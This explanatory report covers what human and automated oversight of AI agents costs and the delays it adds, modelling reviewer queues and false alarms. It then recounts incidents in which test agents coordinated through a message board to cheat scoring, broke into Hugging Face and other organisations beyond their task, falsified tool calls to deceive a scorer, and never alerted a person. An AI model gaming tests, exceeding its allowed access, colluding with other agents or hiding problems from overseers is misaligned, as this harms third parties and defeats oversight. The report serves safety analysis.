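Neither human nor automated approval helps much when the reviewer cannot see the danger. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a download tool that steals the user's data. The command looks like a normal part of the task, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected the agents.

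## How much delay and reviewing work does each design cost?

Delay and reviewing work affect safety as well as cost, because people switch off safeguards that get in their way. OpenAI, writing about its own code review agent, says that users bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and a person needs two minutes to judge one call. The table compares four ways of using people to oversee the agents.

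| Arrangement | Delay for the agents | Human work | Harm possible before anyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Every call waits | 1,000 requests an hour, so at least 34 people | None, unless the person approves a bad action |
| A person approves flagged actions | Only flagged calls wait | 100 requests an hour if a check flags 10%, so four people | All the harm from any dangerous action the check misses |
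| A person watches live and can interrupt | None | 10 people, if each follows five agents | Whatever the agent does before the person notices and the stop takes effect |
| A person reviews the work afterwards | None | As much as the company chooses, such as two people to read 5% of calls | Everything the agent did before the review |

Watching agents live takes more work than it seems to. Someone following five agents sees a new call every 36 seconds on average, less than a third of the time they need to judge one. They can notice an agent that is obviously doing the wrong job, but they can't check each command.

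### How quickly can the harm become permanent?

Live watching and later review are adequate only if a person can notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent. In the earlier bulk deletion, three agents' jobs removed 60 files a second. If the storage service destroys files immediately, a watcher who stops all the jobs after a minute still loses 3,600 files, and a reviewer who looks an hour later finds all 60,000 gone. If the service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the reviewer can still restore them.

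An email to a customer becomes impossible to recall almost as soon as the agent sends it, so only approval beforehand can prevent harm from a bad one. By contrast, an agent that mistakenly leaves a rented computer running at $2 an hour wastes at most $48 before a daily review. The same agent may do both, so a company should choose a design for each kind of action rather than for the agent as a whole.

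OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows that reviewing agents' actions afterward can require little human work. A separate model reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, according to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people. That is about seven a day, and many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. But an agent could delete a database and finish its work before the review began. OpenAI hopes eventually to make the monitor fast enough to block actions before they run.

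Reviewing an action after it has run can also protect the next step, but only if the review finishes before the agent acts again. In ClawSentry, Wang and colleagues use evidence from completed actions to scrutinize later ones more closely.

### How long does a flagged action wait?

With 50 agents and 10% of calls flagged, reviewers receive 100 requests an hour. Four reviewers who each take 2 minutes per request can handle 120 an hour. A request waits about 2 minutes on average before its 2-minute review begins. If the check flags 11.5% of calls instead, reviewers receive 115 requests an hour and the average wait rises to about 11 minutes.

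These figures come from the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. Let *λ* be the number of requests an hour, *μ* the number one reviewer can handle in an hour, *c* the number of reviewers, and *a* = *λ*/*μ*. With four reviewers, calculate

*B* = (*a*⁴/24) × 4/(4 − *a*) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6.

The chance that every reviewer is busy when a new request arrives is *P* = *B*/(*S* + *B*), and the average wait in hours is *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*).

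At 100 requests an hour, *a* is 3.33, *B* is 30.9 and *S* is 16.1, so *P* is 0.66. Dividing *P* by the spare capacity of 20 requests an hour gives 0.033 hours, or 2 minutes. At 115 requests an hour, *P* is 0.91 and the spare capacity is 5, which gives 0.18 hours, or 11 minutes.

| Requests an hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
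| 115 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 59 minutes |

The wait rises so sharply because reviewers can't save idle time for later. When requests arrive in a cluster, reviewers can clear the backlog only with the capacity left over from handling new requests. At 100 requests an hour, a backlog of 10 takes about half an hour to clear. At 115, it takes about two hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before then. A fifth reviewer would cut the average wait at 115 requests an hour from 11 minutes to about 50 seconds.

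The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that reviewers take requests from a single line and have no other work.

Agents must also keep making requests at the same rate while earlier ones wait, for example by working on something else. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, it makes no new requests in the meantime, which limits the length of the line. In the 115-request case, the wait would average only about 1.4 minutes, but the agents would do about 11% less work.

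Real delays may be much longer than the formula suggests. According to Anthropic, agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight and return finished code for review by morning. If 100 two-minute requests were waiting at nine o'clock, four reviewers would need 50 minutes to clear them, even if no more arrived. Reviewers also have other work. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review of a code change was often measured in hours.

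### False alarms when danger is rare

The number of alerts a person has to review depends mostly on how often the check flags harmless actions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a company uses a check with the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March, but sends every alert to a person. The check flags about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%) and about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones (it misses 17%). The person receives about 48 alerts, about one in six of them for a dangerous action.

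The company could make the check stricter by using only auto mode's fast filter.

| | Both stages | Fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% | 6.6% |
| Alerts | 48 | 858 |
| Real dangers among them | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Reviewing time at two minutes each | 1.6 hours | 29 hours |

With the stricter setting, the reviewer sees one more dangerous action but has to check 810 more alerts. If each alert takes 5 dollars of the reviewer's time and each dangerous action would cost 10,000 dollars, the change covers its cost only if the reviewer catches at least 39% of the dangerous actions they see, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%.

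The stricter setting could even make the company less safe. When only one alert in 92 is real, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so their daily experience gives them no reason to slow down. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the real dangers when there are 48 alerts. If the extra alerts reduce that to less than about 53%, the company stops fewer dangerous actions than it did before.

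OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code review agent, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer bugs so that developers would trust its findings. OpenAI says the expected benefit of reporting a problem should outweigh the expected work of verifying it plus the damage from a false alarm. This suits bug finding because later testing may catch a missed bug. There is no later test to catch a missed deletion, so a company may reasonably tolerate more false alarms when checking for deletions.

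### What have companies and researchers measured?

Automated checks cost little to run. In security tests by Caldwell and colleagues, the recommended low-cost setting used the open model GLM-5.2 to judge each tool call. It caught 87% of violations at a computing cost of 0.32 cents a call. For high-stakes work they recommended Claude Opus 4.8, which caught 94% at 0.42 cents a call. Either would cost less than 5 dollars an hour for the 50 agents in the example.

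The human review that follows takes much more time. GLM-5.2 flagged 13% of calls and Opus 19%. At those rates, the 50 agents would produce about 133 requests an hour with GLM-5.2 or 188 with Opus. Four reviewers couldn't handle either number, so the queue would grow while the agents kept up that pace. The tests overstate the share of alerts that would be real in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into violations, and 7.7% of calls were violations. If only 10 calls in 10,000 were dangerous, the GLM-5.2 setting would still raise more than 700 alerts, and about 9 would be real.

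There is much less public evidence on delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible "small impact" on cost and delay but gives no figures. The slower check can reuse most of the fast filter's computation because both read the same material, which should reduce the delay. OpenAI tracks the delay that Auto-review adds, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report it. They report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. At two minutes a request, that would reduce the reviewing time in their example of 10,000 actions from 24 hours to 6 minutes.

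Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and someone has to review the additional code. These customers may be saving time they used to spend waiting for approvals, but keen users of agents may also be more likely to adopt auto mode.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives a widely repeated figure for a banking customer-service agent: human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of variable running costs, and tokens (the units in which model providers charge for use) make up 20% to 25%. McKinsey gives no sample, method or named bank, so the figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate from its own client work, although a Business Times column by Wei You Pan states that McKinsey "found" it. The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and McKinsey notes that tokens cost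 much more in tasks like writing code.

If the estimate is roughly right, halving the amount of review would reduce variable costs by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would reduce them by only about 11%. Even when human review makes up most of an agent's running costs, the whole process can still be cheaper than before. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers, and estimates that even with that review, the total cost per customer could fall from 50–150 dollars to 10–30 dollars.

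#### A software company that outgrew its reviewers

The best evidence of what happens when agents produce more than people can review comes from ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

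The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

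Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by having them review faster.

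He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests the company could safely skip some human review, at least for ordinary code. But these measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which has generous AI budgets, and reviewing finished code differs from approving a command. A bad code change can often be reversed, so the results provide little evidence that it is safe to skip review of actions that are harder to undo, such as payments or permanent deletions.

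### Ways to reduce the load

A company can start by giving agents safe access to what they routinely need. If many harmless actions require review, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. For instance, giving an agent its own folder for temporary files could eliminate many requests. The limits have to be narrow because nobody reviews actions within them.

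Grouping similar requests lets a person make one decision instead of many. This works well when the items are alike, but a reviewer can miss an exception in a long list, such as a branch that a colleague changed yesterday among 13 abandoned ones. One careless approval then allows every action on the list. Software can help by putting unusual items at the top. Grouping also adds delay. If an agent makes two requests an hour and the system waits for five before asking, the first waits about two hours.

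A user can approve one plan instead of each action in a task, and users reject plans much more often than single commands. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. A user may approve "delete my old branches" before anyone knows that a colleague is using one of them. The software can refer actions outside the plan to the user, but a model usually has to decide which actions those are, and it will make mistakes too.

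Random sampling is the only one of these methods that routinely examines actions nobody flagged, so it can reveal what a check is missing. It is a poor way to catch a particular dangerous action. If a person reads a random 5% of the 10,000 actions, the review takes about 17 hours, and the sample has only a 40% chance of including any of the 10 dangerous ones. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 2,600 actions, which would take more than 86 hours. A company can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from actions that affect shared data or money, as long as it still samples some of the rest.

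Holding only irreversible actions for approval focuses reviewers on the actions they couldn't undo later. If 2% of the 50 agents' calls were irreversible, people would receive 20 requests an hour, which would take one reviewer 40 minutes. In a Business Times column, Pan recommends a similar approach for banks, but would also consider the value at risk, the effect on customers and how uncertain the case is. A large transfer to a new recipient might need a person's judgement, while assembling documents within tight limits might not.

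Deciding in advance which actions are irreversible is difficult. An agent might shorten the time a storage service keeps deleted files, then delete some files. Each step looks reversible by itself, because anyone could change the setting back and deleted files are normally recoverable, but together they can make the loss permanent. Reading a password changes nothing, but the agent may later include it in a message that looks routine. A reversible mistake also becomes permanent if nobody finds it in time. If a company lets agents delete files without approval because it can restore them for 30 days, someone still needs to review the deletions within those 30 days.

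## What did monitoring and intervention achieve in real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. People investigated the alert and decided not to stop the test. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

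### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

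They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software server as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most joined to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

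| Date | What agents did | What people and monitoring tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier training runs left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made the server fail | After another alert, responders found the compromise, took the server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
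| 6–7 July | | OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter limits and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board | No known response |
| 11–12 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems and spread through them | No known response from OpenAI |
| 13 July | Some agents were still active | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
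| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool alerted OpenAI |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

By the time Hugging Face locked them out, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They had also taken credentials, read some private data and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

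On 27 June, the monitoring tool correctly raised an alert, but the human advice to continue was a mistake. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The alert about hacking may have been easy to dismiss because it came from a test of hacking. The responders had even traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board.

The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it only addressed the server's weaknesses, not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen agents using one in May. The company had the information it needed, but that information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from resuming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act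 on.

The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face the next day, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its monitoring detected the attack on Hugging Face directly.

Stopping the agents completely also took time. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, they found one more version of the model and shut it down. OpenAI seems not to have had a complete list of where the model was running, which an administrator needs in order to stop it.

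Hugging Face's lockout was only part of the reason the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. The lockout did work against the remaining agents. One found that its stolen credential no longer worked and told the others that this method of attack had failed. Another took the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

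### Why did no agent warn a person?

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, and one noted that it had no user to notify. A few treated the message board as the authority and raised their concerns there.

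The agents sometimes restrained themselves or each other. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and obeyed when a third agent vetoed this as social engineering. But although the third agent objected to the email, it had itself found the stolen credentials and developed the first successful attack on Hugging Face.

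The agents could often tell that something was wrong, but this rarely changed what they did and never led them to involve a person. Developers could give agents an obvious way to report problems. This would help agents that saw no way to report them, but would not by itself be enough for agents that thought reporting was someone else's job.

The count of three to six is uncertain because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and it could easily have missed an agent that briefly considered raising the alarm. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The finding that no agent raised the alarm is more reliable, because OpenAI's account would probably also have mentioned a warning that reached someone.

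### The breaches Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, with the earliest incidents dating to April.

In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, this was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

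| Model | What it did | Known harm | Did it recognise that its target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name, in four runs | It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Yes, in all four runs, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one to enter a security company's infrastructure | It considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
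| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It compromised the application | Yes, and it stopped |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. For the earliest breaches, about three months or more may therefore have passed before anyone responsible knew.

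Anthropic stopped on suspicion, which was a better response than OpenAI's on 27 June, though Anthropic had the advantage of knowing what had just happened to OpenAI. The individual attacks were long over by the time Anthropic stopped, so the halt could only prevent further breaches.

Anthropic describes no attempt by any of the models to warn a person. Mythos 5 came closest to catching its own mistake. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged the environment, and never reconsidered. The false statement in its instructions had misled the model both when it acted and when it checked its action, and further reasoning only gave it more ways to defend the mistake.

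The research model provides the clearest example in these incidents of an agent stopping a harmful action by itself. It noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the test, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack. But it had already broken in, and Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner.

Anthropic sees a possible trend, since its newest model behaved best and its oldest worst. But it cautions that the comparisons were not controlled, because the models faced different scenarios and some may have had much clearer evidence than others that they were in a real system.

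### What noticed the intrusions in time to help?

Automated checks run by outsiders limited the harm in two cases. In one, the public registry PyPI automatically removed the package Mythos 5 had published there after about an hour. This probably prevented many more installations, but 15 systems had already run the package.

Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts and look for combinations that suggest a real attack. This system flagged the intrusion. The company then used other agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. People revoked credentials, removed the attackers and rebuilt the affected machines.

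The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the delay before an alert reached a person was part of the problem, although the company does not say how long it was.

Another safeguard delayed the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Such delays can allow more damage during an attack, so responders need tools they have already tested on real attack commands.

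### What did the companies add afterwards?

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding. Much of its research work, including these tests, was monitored less. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover all use of models with access to tools. A separate monitor checks for behaviour such as deception, attempts to get around security and destructive actions.

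OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

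The rule about pausing may matter most. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they had a conclusive reason not to. The rule relies less on the judgement of a tired or hurried person, but it will also stop more harmless work.

Pausing the agents an hour after an alert would have been soon enough in some of these incidents but not others. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their first command about eleven and a half hours after the first leak of internal data. The package that Mythos 5 published did all its known damage in about an hour. To prevent that damage, a monitor would have had to send an alert earlier, while the model was still trying to get the accounts it needed to publish.

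OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence that its safeguards would have helped:

- It says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.
- Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.
- When it repeated the hacking test with Codex's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.

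All three results come from OpenAI, which describes the last two as preliminary. OpenAI also improved its detection methods using knowledge of what the agents had done, so success on this incident is weak evidence about the next one. It gives no false positive rate for the monitoring. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it.

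Reading the agents' reasoning suited this case because they stated their intentions openly. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. A later OpenAI review found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during one of the research model's training runs, in which the model was sometimes rewarded for them. Monitoring that run could have given a much earlier warning. Monitoring would be less useful with a model that had learned to keep such plans out of its written reasoning.

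The records of the agents' actions were less reliable than their reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified tool calls or results. These were small, obvious tests, and the falsifications were meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods, but the discrepancy is a reason to compare an agent's transcript with records from the systems it used.

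Anthropic has promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but its account of the incidents includes no test of this. Its review shows that reading transcripts can uncover breaches that everyone had missed, but not whether the company can now do so while a test is still running.

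Outsiders have checked little of this. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and had access to unredacted transcripts, but their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July onwards. Their report therefore does not independently assess the decision on 27 June or the response on 20 July.

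METR has called for broader investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic said in July that it was in talks with METR about a review of its own incidents.

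### Why can't published incidents give a failure rate?

A failure rate needs two numbers: how many dangerous actions agents attempted, and how many of them the safeguards missed. Published incidents provide neither.

The number of publicly known incidents doesn't show how often safeguards fail, because it also depends on how hard companies look for failures. Suppose two companies' agents each attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. The first company's safeguards miss 10 (1%) and the second's miss 500 (50%), but the second company rarely looks for problems, so the public hears about 2 incidents from each. A company that searches harder may even look worse. Anthropic's three incidents became public because it searched for them, and a developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose.

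Counting how often monitoring failed in known incidents is also a poor measure of how well it works, because successful interventions tend to go unrecorded. Anthropic's monitoring caught none of its breaches as they happened, but if it had caught an agent in time, there would have been no breach to count.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it has the opportunity, because most of those runs may never have led it to one. Four of the six came from a single scenario, and the rate for that scenario would be 40% if Anthropic had run it ten times. The count includes only breaches that the reviewers recognised.

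Participation rates for the Hugging Face attack differ just as widely, depending on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 30,000, only about 2% took part. The participating agents also influenced each other, so their actions were in one sense a single failure that spread rather than 700 independent failures.

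Both companies had also switched off safeguards that their products normally use, to measure what the models could do. They had given the models tasks that called for hacking. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would cause similar harm, or how often its safeguards would stop it.

Anthropic's review comes closer to a usable method than a collection of news reports does, because it started with a complete set of runs and searched for breaches that nobody had complained about. To estimate how often its safeguards fail, a company would also have to record the dangerous actions those safeguards blocked, and plant known dangerous actions to find out how many its reviewers miss.
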